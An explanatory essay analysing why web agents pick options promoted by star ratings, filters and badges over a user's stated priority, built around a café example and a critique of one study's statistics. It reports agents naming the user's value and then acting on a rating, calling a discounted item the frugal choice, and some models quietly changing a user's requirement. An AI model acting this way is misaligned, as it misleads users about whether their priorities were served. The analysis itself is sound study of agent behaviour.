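# How web agents use ratings and filters in place of a user's stated priorities

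## How a web agent chooses, and what counts as a shortcut

A web agent is a language model that reads pages, clicks, types and scrolls on a user's behalf, for tasks such as shopping, booking travel and finding places to eat. For many of these tasks, the user states a priority that should govern the choice, such as the lowest price, vegan food or respect for tradition. Websites also show every visitor their own signals, such as star ratings, "bestseller" labels and a default order of results. Agents often pick the options that these signals promote, even when the user has said that something else matters. There are several explanations for this behavior, and according to one of them, it is often not a mistake.

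### The loop

A language model operates a browser through a developer's program, which sends it the page, carries out the model's chosen action, and returns the result. With Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, the model can receive the page as an accessibility tree, which is a text outline of the page's links, buttons and boxes with a short tag on each. The model replies with an action, such as clicking the element tagged "ref_2", and the cycle repeats after the program performs it. Google's *Computer use* works from screenshots instead. With Gemini 3.x models, each action also comes with an "intent", a line giving the model's reason for the step.

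A reasoning trace is the agent's written explanation of its steps, which may or may not reflect what drives its actions. The trajectory is the full sequence of pages the agent sees and actions it takes.

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, describe the loop formally. At step *t*, the agent picks an action *a*ₜ based on the current observation *o*ₜ and a record of everything it has seen and done so far. The site then moves to a new state, *s*ₜ₊₁ = *T*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ), where *T* is the fixed rule for what each action does, and the agent receives a new observation. Their shopping agents can take nine actions, including clicking, filling in a box, scrolling and going back.

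The observation is much smaller than the state. A shop may stock 300 kettles, but the agent has information only about those it has loaded and read. Cherep and colleagues give their agents only the part of the page that would fit in the browser window, so the agents have to scroll for the rest. Anthropic's page-reading command likewise returns only visible elements unless the model requests all of them. The agent can't consider an option further down the page until it takes an action to reach it.

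The agent's own behavior determines when it stops, unless it reaches a preset limit. In the sample code for Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a related product for whole desktops, the loop runs until the model requests no further action or reaches a limit on the number of rounds. Cherep and colleagues end a run when the agent puts any product in the cart, or after ten actions. Nothing in the basic loop checks whether the agent has looked at enough options.

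### What the controls on a page do

In *What Is an Ecommerce Filter?*, a guide from the Baymard Institute, which studies how people use online shops, MacDonald (2026) distinguishes three easily confused controls. A search queries the catalogue by keyword. A filter narrows the results by an attribute, such as "4 stars and above". A sort reorders the results without removing any.

*AdaptArena* (Shin, Lù and colleagues, 2026) tested agents running on six models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4, in tasks where the agent had to work out the user's preferences from past browsing. One of the most frequent errors was to sort the products when the user's preference called for a filter. If a user wants only kettles under $50, sorting from cheapest to most expensive still leaves kettles of up to $200 in the list, so it helps little unless the agent also knows to stop reading at $50.

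If an agent reads only the top of a page, sorting can hide products from it just as a filter does. One simulated shop in *ShopGym* (2026), a framework for testing shopping agents, initially displays 24 products and a "Load more" button, so products ranked 25th or lower stay off the page until the agent clicks. The shop has eight sort orders and two filters, "Available" and "On Sale". None of these sorts or filters by durability, so an agent shopping for someone who cares about it has to read about the products themselves. At a glance, each product card shows a star rating, a price and sometimes a badge.

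Ratings and badges make some options stand out without removing any. According to *Badges of Honor*, a guide by Manny_Amazon on Amazon's seller forum, the Best Seller badge follows sales rank, while Amazon's Choice takes account of ratings, price, popularity, availability and fast delivery. An agent that treats a 4.6-star rating and an Amazon's Choice badge as independent points in a product's favour therefore counts the rating twice.

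### Values, preferences, cues and proxies

Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, distinguish two kinds of priority a user might state. A value is a broad, lasting aim, such as tradition or care for nature. An agent must interpret a value before using it to decide what to click, and more than one interpretation is reasonable. For example, a shopper who cares about people and nature might buy from a local firm, or choose the eco-friendly product or the one that will last longest. A preference is a concrete wish for the task at hand, such as vegan food, and it often matches a control on the page.

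How well a site's filters and sorting options match a user's priority depends on the form the priority takes. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) separates hard requirements ("a laptop under $1,000") from comparative preferences ("the cheapest laptop"). A price filter handles the first and a price sort handles the second, provided the listed price is the real one. No standard control handles a priority such as "tradition".

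A cue is anything on the page that makes an option stand out, such as a star rating, a badge, a discount label, or a place near the top. A proxy is a cue that someone uses as a stand-in for a quality that is harder to observe. For example, a shopper who wants good coffee may use star ratings as a rough guide to quality.

A web agent has to rely on proxies because it can't taste the coffee. A café's rating is a proxy for quality, just as its founding year is a proxy for tradition. The agent is at fault only when it takes a shortcut, which means letting a cue decide the choice without checking the options against the user's stated priority.

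This definition depends on how the agent chooses, regardless of which product it buys. Li and colleagues count a purchase as optimal when no other available product serves the user's objective better. An agent can make an optimal purchase by a shortcut if the cue and the user's priority happen to favor the same product. A careful agent can also miss the best option, for instance because a page gives the wrong founding year.

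A deliberate choice, by contrast, has four steps:

1. Turn the priority into evidence that the agent can observe on a page.
2. Gather that evidence for several options.
3. Compare the options on it.
4. Commit to one.

When a site has a control that matches the user's preference, the first three steps may take only a click or two. For a value, the first step takes some thought, and the second usually takes the most work.

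### Five cafés

In this invented example, a user tells an agent, "Find me a café for Saturday morning. I value tradition." A review site lists five cafés in the area, highest rating first.

| Café (invented) | Rating | Founded | Ownership | With a 4-star filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halo Coffee | 4.7 | 2021 | National chain | Stays |
| Birch Street Espresso | 4.5 | 2017 | Two business partners | Stays |
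| Northside Roasters | 4.3 | 2009 | Regional chain | Stays |
| The Copper Kettle | 4.1 | 1988 | Independent, second owner | Stays |
| Lindqvist's | 3.9 | 1961 | Same family since it opened | Disappears |

The results page shows only names and ratings. The founding year and the owner appear on each café's own page.

A deliberate agent might read "tradition" as age and family ownership. It opens all five pages, finds that Lindqvist's is the oldest café and the only one still owned by its founding family, and recommends it, ideally mentioning its 3.9 rating. If typing the query, pressing Enter, opening a page and going back each count as one action, this takes eleven actions.

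The shortcut takes four. The agent types the query, presses Enter, ticks "4 stars and above" and opens the top result. It recommends Halo Coffee, a chain café from 2021 and the worst of the five on the one thing the user mentioned. (Gebreegziabher and colleagues recorded real runs of much this shape.)

As the table shows, the filter removed Lindqvist's, the best option, but this didn't change the outcome of the run. Without the filter, the agent would still have picked Halo Coffee if it had gone straight to the top result. The Copper Kettle passed the filter and lost only because the agent never opened its page.

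The example is also easier than a real site might be, because every café's page gives its age and owner. In 2019 Yelp began selling "Business Highlights" for $2 a day, or $1 if bought with search ads. A business could choose up to six badges for its page, two of which would appear in search results. Years in operation was one of the options, and Fortune (2019) reported that family ownership was another. Under such a scheme, Lindqvist's has a badge for its age only if the family pays for one, so the lack of a badge is no evidence that a café is new. An agent that simply picks a café with a "family-owned" badge has replaced a poor proxy with a better one, but it has not necessarily done any more checking.

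### Three uses of the same filter

If the user had said, "I value tradition, but nothing under four stars," the rating would be part of the stated priority. The agent should then apply the filter, which would remove Lindqvist's, and the right answer would probably be The Copper Kettle.

Or suppose the user said nothing about ratings, but the city has 400 cafés. Opening every page would be impractical, so an agent might apply the rating filter first and then check the remaining cafés for age and ownership. This is not a shortcut, because the agent still tests options against the user's priority before it commits. If old cafés score about as well as new ones, plenty will remain after filtering. But they may tend to score lower, perhaps because reviewers mark them down for slow service and worn chairs, and then the filter would remove many of the places the user wanted. The agent could guard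 against that by lifting the filter when the remaining cafés look unpromising.

In the remaining case, the agent ticks the filter, takes the first result and never looks for any sign of tradition. Of the three uses, only this one meets the definition of a shortcut.

The click on the rating filter is the same in every case. Whether it is a shortcut depends on the instruction the agent was given and whether it did any checking afterward, so a log entry showing that an agent filtered by rating is weak evidence of a shortcut. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) defines reward hacking as earning high reward without completing the intended task. The café agent's shortcut is not reward hacking, because the agent has no grader to exploit.

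### Where the explanations part

One view is that the filter replaces the user's priority, because the agent registers that tradition matters but then acts on the rating. Another is that filtering by rating is sensible, because ratings are informative and a user who mentions tradition still cares about the quality of the coffee. A third is that the page's layout and the agent's early stopping decide the outcome. Li and colleagues accept that stopping after a few acceptable options is reasonable when the first results are an unbiased sample, but consider it a liability when the site controls what comes first.

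These views overlap, and a single run can fit all of them. They differ on how much ratings affect agents' choices, whether a plain instruction changes that effect, and how to interpret the reasoning trace. If the agent that chose Halo Coffee wrote that high ratings suggest a well-established café, that reasoning may have led to the choice, or it may be a justification that played no part in it. A careful search and a careless one can also produce the same click, which makes it hard to design a test that distinguishes them.

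## The view that the filter replaces the user's priority

The main evidence that agents let a filter replace the user's priority comes from Gebreegziabher and colleagues. They told agents what a user valued, sent the agents to copies of well-known websites, and compared what the agents wrote with what they clicked. Some of the runs fit the view closely, but the statistics support it much less than they seem to.

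### How the study worked

The researchers built six replica sites, modelled on Amazon, Google Flights, Yelp, Avis, Airbnb and Zillow, and filled them with content scraped from the originals. Using copies avoided the anti-bot checks of live sites and kept the pages the same from run to run. The agents had 14 tasks, such as buying milk, booking a flight from Chicago to Singapore, renting a car for a weekend trip and picking a coffee shop to work from.

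Another language model, GPT-4o mini, ordered the search results. It scored how well each item satisfied the query from 0 to 100, with instructions to consider price, value and signs of quality, among other things. So an agent that searched for "coffee shop" and took the first result got the café that GPT-4o mini had ranked highest for that query. The ranking could reflect quality and price, but the query didn't mention tradition.

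The agent got the user's priority from a short persona, which described Sarah, a 30-year-old who values one particular thing in her daily life, and defined that thing. The Tradition persona, for example, defined tradition as "respect for and commitment to cultural, religious, and familial customs". Six personas had a value (Universalism, Frugality, Convenience, Conformity, Tradition or Innovation) and six had a preference (Cost Savings, Vegan, Luxury, Self-Service, Health Consciousness or Support for Local Businesses). In a baseline condition, the agent got only the task.

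Three of the four agents were GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1, which the researchers connected to a browser with the open-source tool Browser-use. The fourth was Operator, OpenAI's web agent. After discarding every run that failed to reach the final page, the researchers had 427 left: 220 with a value, 152 with a preference and 55 baseline runs.

The runs are spread thinly across tasks, conditions and agents. Fourteen tasks, 13 conditions and four agents make 728 combinations. The 427 valid runs were about 76% of the total, so the researchers attempted roughly 560, using only the conditions that suited each task. If no combination ran twice, the study has at most four valid runs, one per agent, in which an agent looked for a coffee shop for someone who values tradition.

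### The café runs

In the run that best fits this view, the agent wrote that it would look for family-owned or long-established cafés. It then searched for "coffee shop", filtered for ratings above four stars, selected the first result and finished. None of these steps concerned a café's ownership or age.

Gebreegziabher and colleagues call this a reasoning-action gap, in which the agent names the user's priority and then acts on something else. They also saw it in shopping, where one agent wrote about sustainability, noticed a discount, put the discounted product in the cart and stopped.

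The café run is persuasive because the agent had already turned tradition into something that a page can show. The site also had the information. A DeepSeek agent on the same site wrote almost the same plan, and then it read through the descriptions for signs of ownership before choosing. So it's hard to blame the filter on a misunderstanding, or on a site with nothing better to offer. (The researchers don't say which model produced the filtered run, so that agent may have been less capable than DeepSeek's.)

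Another agent with the same value made a different mistake. After searching for coffee shops, it wrote that it now needed "filters that align with Sarah's value of Tradition". It was looking for cafés that emphasize cultural or family customs, "possibly indicated by higher ratings or specific price ranges".

This agent still considered tradition, but it used a high rating as a poor proxy for it. Its wording suggests that it decided to use a filter before it decided what to look for, and then needed a reason why one of the available filters would do. The agent tried to express the user's priority through the closest available filter, so "replaces" is not quite the right word for a run like this.

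The distinction affects how to fix the problem. If an agent abandons a good plan, a reminder to check its choice against the plan might be enough. That reminder wouldn't help an agent whose plan was to filter by rating.

The researchers' labels leave it unclear whether they thought the star filter had replaced tradition as the priority or was a weak proxy for it. They labeled each run aligned, partially aligned (the action approximates the value through a weak or indirect proxy) or misaligned (the action contradicts or ignores the value). They mention the filtered café run while discussing agents that were "only partially aligned". If they gave the run that label, they judged the filter to be a weak proxy for tradition, which is a less serious fault than replacing it.

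### How often it happened

Gebreegziabher and colleagues write that cues such as discounts and advertisements "frequently" overrode the stated values. They report no rate for the rating filter under Tradition or any other value, and there were too few café runs per value for a rate to mean much. The runs show that an agent can state a good plan and then filter by stars instead, but not whether this is common.

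Filters didn't always replace the user's priority. Stating a value made all four agents more likely to take actions that fit it. They moved away from the default, usually the first option on the screen, towards organic products for Universalism and family-owned businesses for Tradition. They also used more filters when given a value, so a filter in the log may be a sign that the agent was trying to serve the user's priority with the controls the site had.

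The discarded runs make the frequency even harder to judge. An agent that opens eight café pages has more chances to get stuck than one that ticks a filter and takes the top result, so discarding failed runs may remove careful runs more often than hasty ones. The counts are weak evidence of this. Fourteen tasks and four agents make 56 baseline combinations, and 55 baseline runs survived. If each combination ran once, only one baseline run failed, and the rest of the roughly 135 failures happened to agents that had a value or preference to follow.

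The persona prompt makes the reasoning traces harder to interpret. Its instructions required agents to report how they were thinking about the user's value, so a mention of tradition may show only that the agent complied. Agents also had to refer only to the value mentioned and not "make up new values". If an agent reasoned that Sarah would like a traditional café but would also like good coffee, this rule would discourage it from saying so. It might then use the rating filter without comment, which would look like a reasoning-action gap, or describe the rating as a sign of tradition, which would look like a rationalization. Some of the odd reasoning in the study may come from this rule. The personas had only one value each, as the researchers acknowledge, though most people who care about tradition care about other things too.

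### Three ways of reasoning

The researchers sorted the agents' written reasoning into three types. In interpretive reasoning, the agent connects an abstract value to something on the page, as when it decides that tradition means family ownership. In procedural reasoning, it lists the steps that will satisfy the request, such as ticking a particular filter. In rationalization, it uses the language of the value but acts on a generic cue. The researchers give the example of an agent clicking on a discount in the name of Universalism.

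Agents reasoned mostly interpretively when the user stated a value and mostly procedurally when the user stated a preference. When GPT-4o booked a flight for a user with a stated value, it filtered for shorter flights, looked over the connections and compared several before choosing. When it shopped for headphones for a user with a stated preference, it searched for "discount headphones", applied a price filter and picked a pair. Procedural runs were shorter and contained less explanation.

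Agents sometimes interpreted preferences strangely, even though preferences often match a control. Most agents decided that doing the task online already satisfied Self-Service. One agent shopping with a preference for local businesses filtered for the milk brand Hoosier Hill Farm, which "might be a local choice", apparently because of its name. An agent given a value rather than a preference reasoned that organic milk was innovative. None of these cases involves a rating. They suggest that replacing the user's priority with star ratings is one case of a wider habit, in which the agent finds a candidate and then finds a way to describe it as what the user wanted.

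The three types of reasoning overlap. The researchers give a plan to look for family-owned cafés as an example of interpretive reasoning. The filtered café run began with the same plan, so its reasoning was interpretive until the agent acted. "Rationalization" also implies that the justification came after the decision. Nobody can establish that by reading the text next to the click, so tests of whether reasoning traces can be trusted have to change what the agent sees.

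### Comparing sequences of actions

To show that stated values change behavior, the researchers also measured how similar the runs were. They wrote each run as a list of actions and split it into bigrams, which are pairs of consecutive actions. The filtered café run would become *search, filter, select, finish*, with three bigrams: (search, filter), (filter, select) and (select, finish). Counting how often each possible bigram occurs turns a run into a list of numbers, or vector. The similarity of two runs with vectors *u* and *v* is the cosine of the angle between them:

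similarity = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

The result is 0 if the runs share no bigrams and 1 if they have the same bigrams in the same proportions. A run that went *search, scroll, select, finish* shares only (select, finish) with the café run, so their similarity is 1/3.

Pairs of runs with the same value or preference had an average similarity of 0.17, compared with 0.08 for pairs with different ones. Gebreegziabher and colleagues take this as evidence that a stated value consistently steers what agents do. An effect in that direction is plausible, but 0.17 is low. Two runs with the same value typically had less in common than the two short runs above.

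Part of the gap may also come from the tasks. Not every condition suited every task (a vegan preference doesn't apply to buying a condo, for example), so runs with the same value may more often come from the same site, where the same actions are available. The researchers report p < 0.001, but the 372 runs with a value or preference form about 69,000 pairs, and each run appears in hundreds of them. If a test treats those pairs as independent, almost any difference will be statistically significant.

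A more basic difficulty is that the similarity measure can't detect the substitution this view is about. The researchers reduce "filter for nonstop flights" to the single word "filter", so a run that filters for family-owned cafés and a run that filters for four stars would get a similarity of 1 if their other actions matched.

### Badges and shorter runs

The study's most dramatic results concern promotional badges. The researchers added labels for discounts, best sellers and popular choices to the results in six of the 14 tasks, and counted steps, each of which is one round of reasoning and acting.

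| Agent | Value, no badges | Value, badges | Preference, no badges | Preference, badges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.86 | 2.60 | 5.08 | 2.71 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.36 | 3.14 | 5.45 | 3.25 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.36 | 3.40 | 4.55 | 2.67 |
| Operator | 4.62 | 3.83 | 4.86 | 3.50 |

Every agent took fewer steps on the tasks with badges. GPT-4o with a value took less than half as many. Operator's two drops were smaller than the others' and not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that badges cut exploration short.

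The comparison is between different tasks. The researchers mention that buying things on the Amazon replica generally took fewer steps than renting cars. If shopping always took three steps and car rental always took six, whatever was on the page, and only the shopping tasks had badges, then badges would appear to halve the number of steps even though they had no effect. The text doesn't name the six tasks, so a reader can't tell how close the study is to this extreme.

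The published test results suggest the same thing. In runs with a value, Claude's averages were 6.36 and 3.40, both with a standard deviation of 1.3, and the researchers report a *t* statistic of 4.19. The study has about 55 value runs per agent, which would give a *t* of around 8 when split between the two kinds of task. Fourteen data points, eight without badges and six with them, would give a *t* of about 4.2. It looks as though each data point was the average for one task, and the figures for the other agents imply similarly small groups. In that case the test compares eight tasks with six other tasks, and can't separate the effect of the badges from the effects of other differences between the tasks.

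The researchers ran a regression on the pooled data, controlling for the model and the type of task, and report that badges still reduced steps (p < 0.001). This helps only with types of task that appeared both with and without badges, for instance if one hotel booking had them and another didn't. They don't give the size of the remaining effect. A matched control, with the same task and options shown without badges, would have answered the question directly.

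One observation avoids the problem because it took place on a single page. When agents bought headphones for a user who valued Frugality, they consistently took the first item with a discount badge and called it the frugal choice, although comparable headphones without a badge cost less. The agents followed the badge when it conflicted with the user's priority, which is better evidence for replacement than any of the step counts. However, the persona defined frugality as restraint in buying and resourceful use of what one has, which doesn't strictly require the lowest price. The badged item's place in the list may also have influenced the choice.

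If discount badges do make agents stop early, it is more believable that star ratings could do the same, but the step counts include no comparison between pages with and without ratings.

### What agents chose when the user stated no priority

If a cue replaces the user's priority, the agent presumably already has some inclination towards that cue, which should be visible in baseline runs, where no value or preference is stated. Gebreegziabher and colleagues found that agents in these runs took fewer steps and leaned towards low prices and social approval, tendencies they call frugality and conformity.

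The researchers calculated each purchase's price percentile among the available items, with the cheapest near the 0th percentile and the most expensive near the 100th. The average was about the 28th percentile for milk, the 42nd for shoes and the 9th for headphones. Every carton of milk and every pair of headphones came from the cheapest 40%.

These numbers probably describe very few purchases. If each agent ran once, there were only four for each product. The mean and median for headphones are both 9.38, as they would be if every agent had bought the same pair. Half of the shoes came from the cheapest quarter, and none of the rest were below the 40th percentile. For the overall mean to reach 41.84, that other half must have averaged above the 58th percentile, which is slightly more expensive than the typical pair.

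The order of the results could also explain why an agent chose cheaper products. GPT-4o mini had instructions to consider price and value when it ordered them. If it put cheaper products near the top, an agent that simply took the first result would appear to favor low prices without having compared any.

For ratings, the only evidence is what the agents said. When prices didn't decide the choice, agents often made remarks such as "this product looks fine and has ratings", and they treated stars and bestseller badges as sufficient reason to commit. The researchers give no percentiles for the ratings of the chosen products, so there is no figure for the lean towards high ratings, which matters most for this view.

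"Conformity" may also be too strong a name for this behavior. The study defines the value as restraining disruptive impulses and adhering to social norms, and buying well-reviewed headphones is at most loosely related to that. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on tasks where two values conflict. On a standard inventory of basic values, Conformity tended to be among the three that agents favored least. Those tasks took place in simulated software environments rather than on shopping sites, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other. But agents' responses to a few star ratings don't justify inferring a general urge to conform, because the agents may just be using whatever evidence of quality is in front of them.

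The baseline runs, in which agents had no instruction, could have tested this view better. If the rating filter had fully replaced the preference for tradition, agents looking for a traditional café should choose the same cafés as the baseline agents. The researchers ran both conditions but don't report how often the choices matched.

### Longer runs and better choices

Gebreegziabher and colleagues also found that aligned runs, those that served the user's value, took 1.77 more steps on average than misaligned ones (p = 0.002). Partially aligned runs fell in between and didn't differ significantly from either. The researchers suggest that longer deliberation may be a precondition for alignment, but say this needs more research.

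The relationship is much weaker than the paper makes it look. The researchers used an analysis of variance, which asks how much of the variation in step counts lies between the three groups of runs rather than within them. They report *F*(2, 424) = 6.53 and an effect size, η², of 0.13, which they describe as medium to large. The second number should follow from the first:

η² = (2 × 6.53) / (2 × 6.53 + 424) = 13.06 / 437.06 ≈ 0.03

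The alignment label accounts for about 3% of the variation in step counts, rather than 13%. An η² of 0.13 would need an *F* of about 32. The reported p-value of 0.002 is consistent with an *F* of 6.53, so the error is almost certainly in the effect size.

The figure 424 is the number of runs minus the number of groups, so the test included all 427 runs, 55 of which were baseline runs. The agent had no stated value in the baseline runs, so it couldn't be aligned or misaligned with one. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers labelled these runs.

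The labels also have problems. Under Frugality, the researchers counted both buying the lowest-priced option and applying a discount filter as aligned. An agent could therefore take a shortcut, as defined here, by ticking "deals" and choosing the first result, and still count as having served the user even if it overlooked a cheaper product. Ratings raise the same issue. The researchers accept choosing popular and highly rated shoes as the right behavior under Conformity, and they list high ratings among the things agents sensibly looked for under Luxury. Under Tradition, however, the ratings filter is their main example of a gap. Each of these judgments is reasonable, but a pooled total mixes runs where the cue matched the priority with runs where the two conflicted. Only runs with a conflict can reveal a replacement, and the paper doesn't give separate results for them.

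It's also unclear how consistent the labels were. Three researchers reviewed different parts of the data, and they report no measure of agreement. It is hard to judge consistently which values a behavior reflects. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHabit*, had three language models label 408 agent runs using Schwartz's ten basic human values, the source of several values in the café study. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the models reached 0.383. They reached 0.718 with a set of labels for concrete behaviors, such as when the agent asks the user a question. Deciding whether a purchase fits one named value is easier than rating ten values at once, and people may do it better than models. Still, it would have been valuable to have a second reviewer check some of the labels.

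Even where a longer run did coincide with a better choice, the extra steps may not have been deliberation. In *SimPersona* (2026), a system that simulates online shoppers, giving agents a buyer persona but no particular intention raised the average number of actions per session from 9.1 to 11.1. The average number of products they viewed rose only from 1.29 to 1.39, so the extra actions made them hardly any more thorough. Something similar could explain why agents in the café study took more steps with a persona than without one.

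### Where the habit might come from

Gebreegziabher and colleagues suspect that this behavior comes from the models' training. If the people or systems that rate a model's answers prefer short ones that seem helpful, the model may learn to stop as soon as it has a choice it can justify. They offer this as a plausible cause but didn't test it.

Grading could push agents towards filters more directly. *An Illusion of Progress* (2025), an assessment of web agents, uses an automatic grader that is instructed to fail a run if the agent did not properly apply the filters. For words such as "best" or "highest-rated", the grader checks that the agent used the site's own filter or sort function, unless the page already displays every item. These rules are sensible for a task like "find the cheapest flight", but a developer who tuned an agent to pass such tests would teach it that good searches involve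 filters. There is no evidence that any of the four agents in the café study was tuned this way.

A simpler possible explanation is the software around the model. Browser-use sends its own instructions with every task. One version, a copy of which is on the website Glama, tells the agent to "try to apply filters to be more efficient" if a request includes information such as product type, rating, price or location. "Pick a coffee shop to work from" names a type of place, so the rule could easily apply. The agent that referred to "filters that align with" tradition may have been following this rule. But the instructions also give the user's request the highest priority and tell the agent to keep comparing its actions with that request.

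They also affect the step counts by urging the agent to combine several actions in a single step, such as typing a query and clicking the search button. An average of 2.6 steps could therefore involve five or six clicks, and an agent that got better at combining actions would seem to explore less.

The copy has no date, and the researchers don't say which version they used, so this remains a suspicion. The default instructions still included a set of rules about efficiency in version 0.13.1, according to *AgentTell* (2026), a study of how browser agents leak information through their behavior.

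Operator, which ran without Browser-use, showed the weakest response to badges, but the comparison is too unreliable to show that the missing instructions were the reason. When the user stated a preference rather than a value, the standardized size of Operator's drop was about the same as Claude's. Dong and colleagues provide better evidence that the software matters in general. They ran models in four harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools, and found that changing the harness changed which values the agents' actions favored. A finding about GPT-4o on Browser-use therefore applies to the model and the software together, not to GPT-4o alone.

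### Newer models

All four agents are more than a year old, and nobody seems to have published a rerun of the 14 tasks on the models of late 2026. This is a serious gap because a more capable model might not forget a good plan two steps after stating it, but the tendency to treat ratings as evidence of everything could persist through any number of upgrades.

In the closest recent work, Song and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on 86 everyday tasks. The agents could search the web, run code and ask the user questions, but they didn't shop on websites with filters and badges. In some tasks, the user's requirements couldn't all be met. Apart from some of the smaller versions, the GPT and Claude models generally explained the conflict and proposed an alternative. Qwen's models, and especially Google's, more often broke or changed a requirement without making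 that clear.

Changing a requirement without saying so is close to what the agent did when it promised a family-owned café and delivered a highly rated one. So the behavior hasn't disappeared. Some current models seem much less prone to it than others, but the older results are a poor basis for guessing which. Song and colleagues also measured how similar the models' overall habits were, on a scale where 1 means identical. The Claude models averaged 0.77 with one another, slightly below the 0.80 average for all pairs of models, so Claude Opus 4's behavior in a replica of Yelp is a poor guide to what Claude Opus 5 would do there.

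## The view that filtering by rating is sensible

A person choosing a café for Saturday doesn't have time to read about 400 of them. Star ratings are already on the results page, take almost no effort to read, and carry some information, so an agent that filters by them may be doing what a sensible person would do. Economists and psychologists worked out most of this argument long before web agents existed, and their reasoning also helps explain when the shortcut fails.

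### Good enough

The economist Herbert Simon set out the basic idea in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). He proposed that people have a threshold for what counts as satisfactory, look at options one at a time, and take the first that passes. He called this satisficing in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978). Simon saw no evidence that people facing an even slightly complicated choice can know every option and its consequences and pick the best, as the textbook account of a rational person assumes.

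Looking only for a clearly good option can greatly reduce the number of options to examine. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ variations. When he looked only for a clearly good line of play, he had to examine fewer than 100.

He also answered the objection that a seller who would accept $15,000 for a house would still rather get $25,000 than $16,000, so the two offers shouldn't count as equally satisfactory. One answer was that offers may arrive one at a time, and the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. That applies less well to a web agent, which can go back to the third café after reading about the tenth. His other answer, which fits web agents better, was that if extra quality matters less and less beyond some point, treating everything above that point as equal loses little. This condition probably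 holds when a user is choosing where to get coffee on Saturday, but probably not when they are choosing an apartment.

An agent that ticks "4 stars and above" and takes the first result differs from Simon's satisficer in two other ways. Its threshold is fixed, and the website's designers chose it. In Simon's account, the threshold rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce. In a city where nearly every café has more than four stars, a satisficer would soon raise the threshold.

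Simon also considered people who want several things that have no common measure, such as a job's salary, climate and prestige. Each has its own threshold, and an option is satisfactory only if it meets them all. A user who values tradition and would like decent coffee has two thresholds, and an agent that filters only by rating has tested one of them. Satisficing justifies using the filter, but the agent still has to test the other threshold.

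Simon's lecture describes another way to make a hard decision manageable, by replacing an abstract goal with one that people can observe and measure. He had noticed this in Milwaukee in the 1930s, where two city agencies ran the playgrounds together. Their heads seemed to agree on the program's aims but kept fighting over the budget. One thought of a playground as a green space to maintain, and the other as a place for children to play with adult guidance. Neither could measure how much good an extra dollar would do, so each judged spending by the part of the job he knew.

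An agent that turns "a good café" into "four stars" does much the same. Simon thought such substitutions were everywhere, but he pointed out that no single concrete goal is the right one, and that the choice depends on people's knowledge and surroundings. For a web agent, those surroundings include filters that someone else picked.

### Screening before comparing

People use filters of a kind even without a website. In *Task Complexity and Contingent Processing in Decision Making* (1976), the psychologist John Payne had people choose between apartments and recorded which facts they looked up. They tended to compare two apartments thoroughly, but when there were more, they first eliminated some after looking at only a few facts.

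Amos Tversky modelled choice by filtering in *Elimination by Aspects* (1972). The chooser picks a feature, usually an important one, drops every option that lacks it, and repeats this until one option is left. Tversky thought the procedure was easy to apply and defend, but he warned that it can go badly wrong, because the chooser can end up with almost any option, depending on which features they consider and in what order.

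His example was a television commercial for a computer school. The announcer put about two dozen eggs and a walnut on a table to represent the schools in the area. He then asked how many schools had a particular facility, removed the eggs for those that didn't, and repeated this with other facilities until only the walnut was left. The sponsor's name was inside it. A website that has a filter for ratings but none for age puts its visitors in a similar position, whether or not anyone intended it.

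Tversky's warning suggests screening first on the most important feature, which for this user is tradition. But ratings take much less effort to check, which is a good reason to screen on them first. The strength of that reason depends on how much effort each check takes and how closely the rating is related to what the user wants.

### When to stop looking

Simon's lecture also mentions a rival approach by the economist George Stigler, who used the example of buying a second-hand car. Stigler's buyer follows an exact stopping rule and searches until the cost of another look equals its expected benefit.

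Suppose that examining one more option costs *c*, and that its value to the user is a random number *X*. The best option so far is worth *z*. Another look improves on it by *X* − *z* if the new option is better, and by nothing otherwise. The agent should accept the first option worth at least *z*, where

*c* = E[max(*X* − *z*, 0)]

Below this value, another look is worth more than it costs. If *X* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the right-hand side equals (1 − *z*)²/2, so

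*z* = 1 − √(2*c*)

For a person with a search cost of 0.02, *z* is 0.80, so they should take the first café in the top fifth, which means looking at five cafés on average. If an agent's search cost is a hundredth of that, 0.0002, then *z* is 0.98 and the agent should look at 50 on average. Its total search cost is only a tenth of the person's.

An agent that can search with little effort should set a much higher threshold for accepting a result than a person would. People stop early to save effort that the agent can spend much more freely, so their behaviour is a poor defence of an agent that takes the first acceptable result. If there were only 20 cafés, an agent with a threshold of 0.98 would read about every one of them two times out of three.

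The burden of looking at each café may not be a hundred times smaller for an agent than for a person, because it includes the user's waiting time, the model's fees and the risk that a longer run breaks down. On the 300-task Online-Mind2Web benchmark, *An Illusion of Progress* found that OpenAI's Operator took 2.6 times as many steps as a person needed on the tasks it completed, and up to 44 minutes on difficult ones. A user standing on the pavement might well prefer a slightly worse café in one minute. But those figures come from early 2025, and the conclusion doesn't depend on the factor of a hundred. If the burden is a tenth of the person's, the threshold is still 0.94, and the agent should look at about 16 cafés.

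The rule also assumes that the searcher knows how much effort looking takes and how good the options tend to be. Simon objected that people facing complicated decisions usually can't estimate either, so he preferred a threshold that adjusts with experience. An agent doesn't know them either, so the exact thresholds matter less than whether they rise or fall.

### How far a rating can stand in for a priority

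The stopping rule assumes that the agent can tell how good an option is once it looks at it. An agent that goes by the rating sees only a proxy for quality, and its loss depends on the correlation, *r*, between a café's rating and its fit to the user's priority.

Suppose ratings and fit are jointly normal with correlation *r*, both measured in standard deviations from the average. A café with a rating of *q* then has an expected fit of *rq*. Among 20 cafés, the highest rating is on average 1.87. If *r* = 0.3, the top-rated café has an expected fit of 0.3 × 1.87 = 0.56, compared with 1.87 for the best-fitting café. In general, choosing by rating achieves a share *r* of the expected gain from a full search.

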